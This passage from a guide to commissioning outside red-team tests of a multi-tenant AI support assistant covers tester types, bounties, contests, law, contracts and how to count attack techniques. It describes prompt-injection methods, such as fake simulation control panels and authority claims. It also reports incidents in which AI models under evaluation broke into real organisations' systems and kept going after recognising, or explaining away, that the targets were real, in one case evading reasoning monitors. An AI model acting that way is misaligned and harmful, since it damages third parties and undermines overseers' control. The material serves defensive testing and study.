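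The operator can get some of both by having the contractor start with only what a customer has. In a ten-day test of the support assistant, the contractor might work for three days with an email address and a test order, then receive the map for the other seven. The map has to come second because the contractor can't forget it after reading it.

The operator should also withhold its threat model from outside testers for those three days. A tester who first reads the operator's list of threats will probably spend her time on it, and the operator will lose the fresh assumptions it hired her for. OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to find new risks, and uses defined threats and set report formats for more structured tests.

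### Five kinds of outside tester

The times in this table are rough estimates, and the prices are published examples.

| Kind | What it finds best | Access it needs | Time to results | Price | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted firm | Attack paths through the whole service | Test accounts, and often the design | Weeks to arrange, then days | $25,000 to $200,000 a test | Good, if the contract covers it |
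| Individual expert | Errors that only someone in the field would recognise | A prototype and someone to sit with | Days or weeks | Negotiated | Good, if the contract covers it |
| University group | New kinds of attack and careful measurements | A version that stays the same for months | Months | A $25,000 gift | Limited, since researchers need to publish |
| Bug bounty | Single flaws that anyone can reproduce | What a customer has | Unpredictable | Up to $7,500 or $25,000 for a result | Limited, since many people are looking |
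| Public contest | Many ways to reach a goal that the organiser has defined | A copy that is safe to attack | Months to build, weeks to run | $40,000 to $300,000 in prizes | Poor, unless entry is private |

**A contracted firm** is the usual choice for an operator with one service and a deadline. Its testers can follow an attack from an email through the parser and the model to the payment system, and look for ordinary security flaws along the way. The top of Forrester's price range in the table is eight times the bottom, so two quotes may cover very different amounts of work.

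**An individual expert** suits a narrow question. If a pharmacy becomes a tenant, a pharmacist could spend two days asking the assistant about drugs that customers commonly confuse. A security firm might extract the assistant's hidden instructions but not notice that it had recommended the wrong dose.

**University groups** work more slowly but may study a problem that no client has thought to pay for. NYU (2026) says that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 from Microsoft's alliance. The money is an unrestricted gift, so the group doesn't have to deliver a test or a report by any date. A small operator could instead offer a research group a realistic copy of the service and permission to publish, but this wouldn't suit an operator that needs an answer before a launch.

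**A bug bounty** pays people who report flaws, and its rules shape what they look for. OpenAI runs one for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities, including cases where an attacker's text can reliably take over a user's agent. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI may also reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. The top reward is $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

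A rule like that makes sense for the people who check reports, but it might exclude an injection that works only occasionally and can still cause losses. An operator that copies the rule should ask for a success rate instead of requiring the injection to work every time.

Bounties can also have a much narrower target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant who found a single prompt that would make the model answer all five of the program's biological safety questions. A researcher who got answers to only four might receive a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. This design tests one important claim thoroughly, but it gives researchers no reason to report other odd behavior they notice.

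The operator also has to read every report that a bounty attracts. If the support assistant's bounty brought in 100 reports a month and each took 20 minutes to check, the security engineer would spend about 33 hours a month on them. An operator with one such engineer should probably just take reports at its published security address, without advertising a reward.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

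*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a contest held on Gray Swan's Arena platform from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Its sponsors included Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, each with simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and written criteria for success. In one deployment, entrants had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14.

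The organisers hid the models' names and released new scenarios in four weekly waves. An automated judge scored the entries, and experts from government institutes could rule on appeals. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded speed and being first as well as the number of successes.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%, and attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model for all the target behaviours. The paper reports higher success rates because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can presumably include several attempts. On that measure, attacks planted in material the model read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%.

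Newer models resist these attacks much better, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between the two routes may remain. If so, an outside tester with a week to spend on the support assistant should probably spend more of it on emails, attachments and uploaded manuals than on the chat window.

The contest cost more than its prizes, which work out at less than $3 for each successful attack, because somebody also had to build 44 scenarios, pay for the models and judge the entries. Many of the successful attacks may also use the same weakness. In the later contest that GPT-Red was tested on, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Versions of that template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

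A small operator gets little it can use directly from a contest run by someone else. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. The public got the test software and 95 attacks, all of which worked on an open model from Alibaba and none of which worked on the closed models. Neither contest could have tested the support assistant's tenant filter or cache, because the entrants attacked simulations of other services.

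### Gray Swan's new Arena and the supply of skilled attackers

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the first contest, which offered $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection and new scenarios each week until November 2. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent and bar anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI labs, where vetted entrants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards.

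Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. Fooling a chatbot mainly took ingenuity, but attacking an agent can mean building a fake website or planting images in a forum. Fredrikson put the Arena's community at about 15,000, based on its chat channel. Six weeks later, Gray Swan reported more than 23,000 red-teamers in a press release. The two numbers may count different things, and neither measures how many of these people could find a serious weakness in a well-defended service.

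That number may be small. Dziemian and colleagues say a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. They identified five groups of attacks that worked across several scenarios and models with minimal changes. In four of the five groups, a single person wrote every attack.

Many entrants earn little. For *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, Forbes interviewed a 23-year-old security engineer who had made $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 a challenge. He took part for fun at first and later because he thought the work mattered. An operator offering $5,000 in prizes for breaking a refund assistant would compete with a $300,000 contest for the same few experts, and would have to rely on some of them being interested in refunds.

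Prize rules also affect what outside testers look for. In the human contest reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the shortest successful prompt for a challenge won $200, and anyone could take over the prize by finding a shorter one. This rule encourages people to shorten attacks that already work. An operator that wants to discover unlisted risks should instead pay for the first use of each new technique.

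A sponsor should also ask who may reuse what the entrants find. Forbes reports that Gray Swan uses data from the Arena to train two of its products, an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal. That could benefit all of Gray Swan's customers, including the sponsor's competitors.

### Seven reasons to book a test

An operator should arrange an outside test when any of these seven things happens, unless the test would be premature.

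| Trigger | Question for the outsider | Example for the support assistant | Suitable tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release to the public | Can a stranger cause a loss on our list? | The chat window opens on tenants' websites | A firm |
| New power to act or spend | Can someone's text trigger the new action wrongly? | The assistant can change delivery addresses | A firm, with a fraud investigator |
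| Sensitive data, or several tenants' data in one place | Can one customer reach another's data? | The operator moves all documents to a new search system | A firm that also does penetration tests |
| Missing expertise | Are there errors that we wouldn't recognise? | A pharmacy becomes a tenant | A pharmacist |
| Internal tests stop finding new techniques | Is the service strong, or have we run out of ideas? | Two quarters pass without a new technique | People with a different background from the staff |
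| A serious incident | Have we found the whole cause? | A tenant sees another tenant's order | A firm that had no part in the design |
| A customer's or legal demand | Whatever the contract or law specifies | A bank wants a report before it signs | Anyone the bank or the law will accept |

The support assistant always holds several tenants' data, so the third trigger would always apply. The operator could book one test of tenant separation a year and another whenever it changes the search, the cache or the way it stores documents. One test can cover more than one of these questions, so the annual test might also include a new tool released that month.

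"New power" needs a threshold, or every small feature will lead to buying an outside test. For the support assistant, a reasonable threshold is whether the worst misuse in a day could exceed a limit on the list of unacceptable losses. Letting the assistant refund to a different card would justify a test because it removes the control that currently keeps strangers from profiting, but raising the refund limit from $200 to $220 wouldn't by itself.

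The trigger about new techniques is easy to miss because an internal team can keep finding attacks long after it has stopped learning anything new. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

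The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection mostly held more copies of the same ones. The test was small, and they had picked tasks the original model was weak at, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. An internal team should therefore count distinct techniques instead of successful attacks each quarter.

If staff testers go two quarters without finding a new technique, the service may now be hard to attack, or they may have tried everything they can think of. If an outside tester then finds a new route within days, the staff had run out of ideas. If she finds nothing, the operator can be somewhat more confident that the service is hard to attack, provided she used methods the staff hadn't already tried.

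### When a test would be premature

Outside testing is usually a waste while the operator has serious findings that it hasn't fixed. Suppose the tool service still doesn't compare the order date with the return period. A contractor will spend the first day finding and confirming a wrongful refund that the operator already knows about. The contractor may also miss other flaws, since a tester who can get money the easy way has less reason to look for a harder one.

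The same applies to a part of the service that the operator is about to replace. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early versions don't always give representative answers, and that later changes can make the results useless. An operator that will switch to a new model in three weeks should test after the switch.

An operator also isn't ready for outside testers if its engineers have no time to fix the problems they find. If those problems aren't fixed, the service is as weak as before, and more people know how to break it. Before booking a test, the operator could reserve as many days of engineering time for repairs as it is buying for testing, and postpone the test if it can't.

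There are exceptions. After an incident, the operator may need outside help immediately, even if it has a long list of old problems. An outside report can also be worth buying when managers have ignored the same warning from their own staff, though it is an expensive way to persuade them. And if a service already exposes customers' data, the operator should restrict or switch off the faulty part before considering any tests.

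### What the law requires

No law in the United States or the European Union requires every hosted AI service to hire an outside red team. Existing rules apply to particular developers and industries, and several allow companies to do their own testing.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't require them to use outside testers. A voluntary code of practice commits the companies that sign it to using independent evaluators, with some exceptions. These duties fall on the company that provides the model, so an operator that only rents one would not normally have them. The Act has separate rules for services in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, and allows many providers of those services to assess their own systems.

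California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of very large models. The largest of these developers must publish how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. Older guidance may cite the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Ahmad and colleagues quote that order's definition of red teaming.

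Financial rules are stricter and are not limited to AI. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms that regulators select must undergo a realistic attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. Some may use their own testers but must use outsiders for every third test. The most significant banks must always use outsiders. New York's financial regulator requires many of the firms it licenses to have a penetration test every year, by either internal or external testers. The payment card industry's security standard has a similar annual requirement, which companies must meet under their contracts.

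The support assistant's operator could take on some of these duties by selling to a bank. A European bank may have to include important suppliers in its test, and would then write that into its contract with the operator. For a company of this size, a demand for outside testing is more likely to come from a customer's contract than directly from a statute. A lawyer should check which rules apply before the operator tells a tenant that it complies with them.

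### Comparing the cost of a team and a contractor

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an internal team costs $900,000 a year plus $10,000 for each test, and that a contractor charges $70,000 a test. If *n* is the number of tests in a year, the costs match when

900,000 + 10,000*n* = 70,000*n*

This gives *n* = 15, where either choice costs $1,050,000. The contractor is $300,000 cheaper at ten tests a year, and the internal team is $300,000 cheaper at twenty.

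The fixed cost is realistic, since five security analysts at typical American pay would cost about $875,000. The contractor's price is much less certain. At $25,000 a test, the bottom of Forrester's range, the operator would need 60 tests a year before an internal team paid for itself. At $200,000, the top of the range, it would need only five. Because the break-even point varies so much, the operator would need real quotations for the same piece of work before using it to decide.

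The calculation also ignores differences in how much work goes into each test. Five people who each work 220 days a year supply 1,100 person-days, or about 73 for each of 15 tests. If the contractor charges $2,000 a day, also an invented figure, $70,000 buys 35 person-days. At the break-even point, the internal team therefore supplies about twice as much work for the same money. Some of the team's time will go to meetings and training, but some will go to retesting repairs, which a contractor might charge for separately.

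The break-even calculation leaves out some factors. Hiring five specialists can take most of a year, and the operator may need its first test next month. A contractor who finds nothing useful is also easier to replace than an employee. But the operator's staff have to prepare accounts for a contractor and answer questions. If that work costs $10,000 in staff time per test, the break-even point drops from 15 tests to 13.

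The price comparison's most important omission is that the two kinds of test may find different things. The operator wants to reduce losses, so a test's findings matter as well as its price. If the internal team's sixteenth test of the year repeats techniques from the first fifteen, it is poor value even at $10,000. A $70,000 test that finds a leak between tenants could be better value.

The support assistant's operator runs far fewer than 15 full tests a year. It is deciding whether to add one outside test for $70,000 to an internal programme that costs $30,000. Suppose a leak between tenants would cost it $2 million in lost customers and legal fees, and an outside test would cut the chance of a leak this year from 5% to 2%. The test would then save $60,000 on average, $10,000 less than its price. If it cut the chance to 1%, it would save $80,000 and be worth buying. Nobody can estimate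 the percentages that precisely, so the triggers are a more practical guide than the arithmetic. The operator should buy the test in a year when it moves every tenant's documents to a new search system. In a year when little changes and the internal testers are still finding new techniques every quarter, it could reasonably limit the outside work to a few days on tenant separation and spend the rest of the money on repairs.

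## Contracting and running an outside test safely

Suppose the support assistant's operator is moving every tenant's documents to a new search system and decides to pay a security firm $70,000 to spend 35 person-days attacking the result. Before the work starts, the operator has to write the questions the test should answer, decide what the testers may see, get permission from its suppliers and agree on what will stop the test.

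### Turning threats into test questions

A good test question specifies the attacker, what he starts with and the loss that counts as success. "Is the assistant secure?" is a poor one because no firm could honestly answer yes. CSET similarly says that the threat model determines which tests are fair and which outputs count as harmful.

| Threat | Test question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
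| The new search mixes up tenants | Can one tenant's customer obtain a marked phrase from another tenant's documents? | The reply that contains the phrase, and the search log |
| Wrongful refund | Can a customer with one test order get money that the policy forbids? | The test payment system's records |
| Planted note | Can an email on Monday change what the assistant pays on Thursday? | Both conversations and the stored note |
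| Anything else | Can a stranger cause another loss on our list? | Steps that an engineer can repeat |

The open question needs its own share of the time, perhaps a third, so that known threats don't fill every day.

The operator should also ask how the firm scores its attacks. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the evaluation tools used a language model as the judge. None had built-in support for scoring by people, and their documentation didn't cover how reliable the scores were. The contract should therefore require the full log of prompts and replies as well as the success rates, so the operator's engineer can check a sample.

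### Deciding what testers may know and touch

Besides giving testers a customer's view and the system map, an operator can give them source code or switch off a safeguard. Each choice changes how the results should be interpreted.

| Access | If an attack works | If every attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | A stranger could do the same | The testers may have run out of time |
| Design documents | The weakness is real, but someone must check whether an outsider could learn the same details | Better evidence, because the testers knew where to look |
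| Source code | Someone must confirm the fault on the running service | Good evidence about the code they read, but little about how the model behaves |
| A safeguard switched off | The service depends on that safeguard | The other defences held without it |

Source code is most useful for testing ordinary software such as the tenant filter. An experienced reader might find a missing check in an hour that a tester sending emails could miss all week.

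Switching off a safeguard also makes the test more dangerous. If the operator removes the $200 refund limit to see what else would stop a bad payment, the test must use a payment system that can't move real money. An operator that rents its model can switch off its own filters, but usually not the provider's.

### Permission and legal protection

An operator can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. The support assistant also depends on a model provider, a router, a cloud host, an email service and a payment company, any of which could mistake the test for a real attack.

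Model providers' terms commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards without approval, and a provider may suspend an account that appears to be trying. If the test shared an account with the live service, a suspension could leave all 200 tenants without answers for more than four hours, which the operator has listed as an unacceptable loss. The operator should open a separate account for the test and get the provider's written consent that names the account, the testing firm and the dates.

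Large cloud hosts usually publish rules that let customers attack their own rented machines but forbid flooding them with traffic. The operator should read the current version before signing the contract. If a supplier refuses permission or doesn't reply, a small program that returns prepared responses can replace the supplier's service, but the test then can't find faults in the real connection.

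Many countries make it a crime to enter a computer system without authority, so the contract should state that the named testers have the operator's authority to attack the listed systems on the listed dates. The operator should also promise in the contract not to sue a tester who accidentally goes beyond those limits, then stops and promptly reports it.

That promise doesn't bind a tenant whose data leaks, a supplier that never agreed, or a prosecutor. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it could withdraw that policy, and the policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits. A lawyer should review this part of the contract.

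### Protecting tenants' data and agreeing when to stop

The safest target is a copy of the service that holds only invented tenants, with a unique phrase in each document. The copy's keys should expire on the last day of the test, and the operator should delete the copy afterwards. Testing on a copy can miss faults that depend on real traffic. If the operator allows testing on the live service, it should limit the testers to invented tenants there. If a leak still shows them a real document, they should stop, keep only what proves the fault and phone the operator.

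Either side should be able to stop the test, and they should rehearse doing so. On the first morning, the operator can phone the firm, ask it to stop and time how long its tools keep sending emails.

The firm should phone the operator immediately about anything that could expose a real tenant. Its final report should include the attacks that failed and the number of attempts, or the operator may later pay someone to repeat them. Security firms build their reputations partly by publishing, so a permanent ban on publishing could deter good testers. A 90-day delay, with no tenants named, is a reasonable compromise. The contract should not prevent the firm from warning an outsider the test has harmed.

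### How tests at Irregular reached real organisations

All these arrangements depend on the test environment, meaning the computers, network rules, accounts and scripts that the testers use. In 2026, an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers, had an unintended connection to the public internet. Models being tested used it to enter real organisations' systems.

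*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own agents had escaped a separate test and intruded into Hugging Face. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations the day the review began and had found three incidents by July 24.

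The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, in which they had to break into another machine and find hidden text. In its prompt, Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and it did not limit where they could look. The environment did have internet access, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

The review missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

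| Claude model | Runs | What it reached | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that shared the fictional target's name, and several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 real systems, which ran harmful software that it had put online | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
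| Early Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | 1 | Third parties' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |

By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

On July 29, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident. In an August 4 statement, OpenAI (2026) said a model had exploited a real website because the site's name matched the fictional target's. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

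Meta disclosed its case on August 5 and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the victim's internal environment. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question how the company contains its models and who authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

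TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The breach may be unrelated to Irregular. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as developers whose models reached the internet from Irregular's tests.

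Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single scenario, in which the model helps a malicious employee reach a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name, but their check missed a little-known real domain that matched it. The instructions gave the correct internal addresses, and the vast majority of runs stayed inside the test environment. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. They were hard to spot because hacking test logs are full of suspicious activity.

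This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three cases came from a different scenario. The matching name explains only the Opus 4.7 case, while the open connection explains all of them. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. In November, Irregular's chief executive gave a simpler explanation, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He said the tests ran without configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected this the same day.

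Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test to the internet so that models could download tools. Its instructions listed the networks the models could attack and several off-limits systems, but didn't cover how the models could use the open internet. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The test began on July 25. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed until August.

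### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to do the following:

- Block internet access by default, and check the block before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, have the model try to escape under close human supervision.
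- Confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent that can't finish inside the boundary will often look outside it.
- State the scope in every prompt as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet".
- Monitor each run live, and end any run that leaves the scope.

The original prompts contained a false claim about the environment. An instruction still applies when the network is misconfigured.

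But wording alone may not be enough. In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than model failures. By September, it had concluded that its models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that it wasn't a simulation, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

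Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the cases. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because its reasoning described the targets as simulated. Monitors that block actions during a run caught such behaviour reliably. A firm that uses AI agents should therefore monitor their network traffic as well as their reasoning.

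The other companies announced less. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, credentials and stop conditions. Irregular said it would document each set-up with its customers, recheck fictional names before every run and have people review more of the models' actions. Meta said it was investigating.

On October 16, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It recommends a strict list of permitted network destinations, a monitored gateway for necessary traffic and a fast way to stop an agent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting agents.

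The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it also applies to a firm whose testers use them. A tester's agent might write emails to the support assistant, open web pages and try again after each failure. If the operator calls an invented tenant Harbour Coats and a real shop has the same name, the agent could find that shop's website and attack it. To prevent this, the operator can give its invented tenants web addresses that it owns, or ones ending in .test, which internet standards reserve for testing. The operator should also block the agent from reaching any other destination.

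### Judging a bidder

The people at the sales meeting may not be the ones who do the test. The operator should ask for the testers' names and speak to them. The contract should name them and give the operator the right to refuse replacements.

A redacted sample report is also useful. It should be clear enough for the operator's engineer to work out how to repeat a finding. The engineer can also ask how the firm reports its own mistakes. Woodward told The Record that Irregular's post did not include dates, the names of the people responsible for the repairs, or anything an outsider could check. The British institute, by contrast, had published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection.

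A tester's past findings matter most when they come from similar work. For this test, someone who has found leaks between customers in a shared search system is probably a better choice than someone who has jailbroken fifty chatbots.

Bidders may also have conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often have less power than the AI companies they assess. A small operator has less power over a security firm, but the firm may still want next year's contract. The operator should ask whether the bidder helped to build the service, sells a product that would fix the weaknesses it finds, or works for a competitor. The fee should not depend on how many weaknesses the testers find.

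A small paid trial gives the most direct evidence of how well bidders perform. The operator could set up an old version of the assistant with eight weaknesses that it has since fixed, then pay two bidders for two person-days each, for a total of $8,000. Suppose bidder A finds six of the eight but also makes five false reports, while bidder B finds five, makes no false reports and discovers a new weakness. B is probably the better choice, since false reports take up engineers' time and the operator is paying for new discoveries. With only eight known weaknesses, the difference between five and six could easily be luck.

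The operator can also use the trial to check whether a bidder respects boundaries, by putting a decoy page just outside the written scope and seeing whether the bidder's staff or tools open it.

### Contract terms for a faulty test environment

An ordinary contract covers the targets, the testers and the data, but may not cover a fault in the firm's own equipment. One commentator's October 2026 column in SC Media proposes three terms to cover such faults, but doesn't point to a contract that already uses them.

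The firm would keep a dated record of each run's environment, including the software version, the network access, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether other customers shared the set-up. The firm would also have to tell the operator about any serious defect in an environment that the operator's test had used, even if the defect was found during another customer's test. The operator could ask the firm to check whether its past runs had used the faulty version.

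The Irregular case shows why a customer would want that notice. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. A small customer might wait longer if its contract didn't require notice.

The operator should also require the firm to try to reach a harmless outside address before each run and record the result. A record of the intended settings would not have helped, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection.

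These terms could conflict with protecting tenants' data, because checking old runs requires keeping old records. The contract can require the firm to delete conversations after 90 days but keep its records of versions and network settings for two years.

### A one-page scope for the support assistant

All the details in this scope are invented.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Questions | Does the new search keep tenants apart? Can a stranger cause a wrongful refund? One-third of the time is for other losses on the operator's list. |
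| Dates and people | Three named testers work from March 1 to 12, 2027. The firm has five more person-days for the report and retest. |
| In scope | A copy of the service with three invented tenants: mailbox, chat, attachment parser, prompt builder, search, cache, notes, tool service and staff web page |
| Out of scope | The live service, real tenants and their customers, the router, and the suppliers' own systems |
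| Access | Days 1 to 3: an email address, the chat window and a test order. Days 4 to 10: the system map, the standing instructions, the tool list and the tenant filter's source code. |
| Safeguards | All stay on until day 10, when the operator switches off its injection filter. The payment system never moves real money. |
| Network | People and tools contact only the listed addresses. The firm tests the block before each run and records the result. |
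| AI agents | Every prompt states this scope as instructions. A person supervises, and a monitor watches network traffic and can end a run. |
| Forbidden | Floods of traffic, messages to real people, and software left running after the test |
| Stop at once if | Real personal data appears, a tool contacts an unlisted address, monitoring fails, or either side's contact asks |
| Reporting | The firm phones within an hour about severe findings and reports others within two working days. The final report, due March 26, includes failed attacks. |
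| Data | The firm deletes conversations after 90 days and keeps run records for two years. |
| Later defects | The firm reports serious faults in its test environment within five working days and checks past runs on request. |
| Publication | The firm may publish 90 days after the final report, without naming tenants. |
| Permission | The operator authorises this work and will not sue over accidental breaches that testers report promptly. Written consent from the model provider is attached, with the cloud host's current rules. |

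Because the live service is out of scope, the operator's security engineer still has to run the full-cache test for leaks between tenants herself.

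## Measuring what red teaming found and what it missed

Suppose the security firm that attacked the support assistant delivers its final report on March 26, as its contract requires. The report lists 40 successful attacks. It also says that the testers tried 300 times to get one tenant's documents shown to another tenant's customer, and failed every time. The chief executive asks whether 40 is a lot and whether the documents are safe, and the security engineer can't answer either question from those numbers alone. (These results are invented, as are all the support assistant's results below.)

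### What thousands of working attacks were worth

A count of successful prompts depends mostly on how long a tester keeps repeating a trick that works. In the internal exercise described earlier, one forged reply from "Anna" produced 120 wrongful refunds, which the tester recorded as a single finding. If the tester had left the script running all weekend, she might have had 10,000 successes without learning anything more about the service.

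*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such repetition helps a defender. Help Net Security reported this experiment, in which the model trained on more attacks turned out weaker. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. In both tools a language model writes the attacks, and training makes it more likely to write attacks like those that worked. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

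He and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to resist each collection. They attacked both copies with three methods not used in training, on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, and recorded the result of whichever method did best. The attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

Their explanation is that many of the attacks repeated one technique. Once a tool has found that telling the model the user's task is already finished works, it receives the same reward for using that claim in every later task. Both tools include measures against repetition, but these compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool met its variety target by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

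To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, leaving out names and account numbers. From these descriptions, they listed up to 32 basic techniques for each collection. They then scored how fully each list explained attacks from outside its collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising, or fell, after the first two of nine checks.

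They also built their own tool, which earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a technique that isn't yet on the list. Its score reached about 0.60. Its collection of 8,299 attacks was the largest of the three, and the models trained on it were the hardest to hijack, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, in which the model copies recorded good behaviour instead of learning from rewards. This table gives the number of tasks hijacked out of 40.

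| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The two older tools differ most in the top row, where the gap is eight tasks. The other gaps are only one or two tasks, and one of them is in the opposite direction. Even a gap of eight would occur by chance about one time in ten between two equally weak models. The 40 tasks were also hard ones, in which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

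The study is therefore weak evidence that extra attacks make a defence worse, but fairly good evidence that they don't reliably make it better. The more varied collection had a more consistent advantage, with the lowest number in all four rows. He and colleagues don't claim that variety fully explains this advantage. The tools also differed in how they sampled attacks, and nobody checked the language model's scores against human judgement.

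### Counting techniques instead of prompts

Other attack tools also reuse the same techniques. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorted successful attacks into 34 techniques. More than 99% of the successful attacks by one trained tool, Climbing the Hill, included a claim of authority.

They also ran their own attacker in two ways against the same model, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. Reworking one strong opening attack broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 techniques, while working through the whole list of techniques broke 42.9% using 31. The first method looks better on success rate alone, although the second shows the defender more ways to break the model. Damianakis and Psounis report a similar split in *ASPIRE* (2026), which counts each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment as a separate vulnerability. A search that stuck to what worked succeeded more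 often than a more exploratory one (45.5% against 40.0%), but found 24 distinct vulnerabilities compared with 81.

The comparison with other tools somewhat favours AutoPI, because Damianakis and Psounis also wrote the list of techniques it works through. They tried to correct for this by labelling every attack from its text alone. They also compared the tools at an equal number of successes, since a tool with more successes tends to show more techniques. With 98 successes each, AutoPI had used about 23 techniques and the best other tool about 20, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22 in the full results.

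The engineer can group the firm's 40 successful attacks on the support assistant by the repair that would stop them. Anna's reply in English and the same reply in Polish both fail once the tool service checks the order date, so they belong to one finding. A planted note about missing parcels needs a different repair, so it is a separate finding. Even if the 40 attacks exploit only 12 weaknesses, the engineer should record the technique behind each attack, because a technique that fails to get a refund today may work on the next tool the operator adds.

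### What an attack success rate depends on

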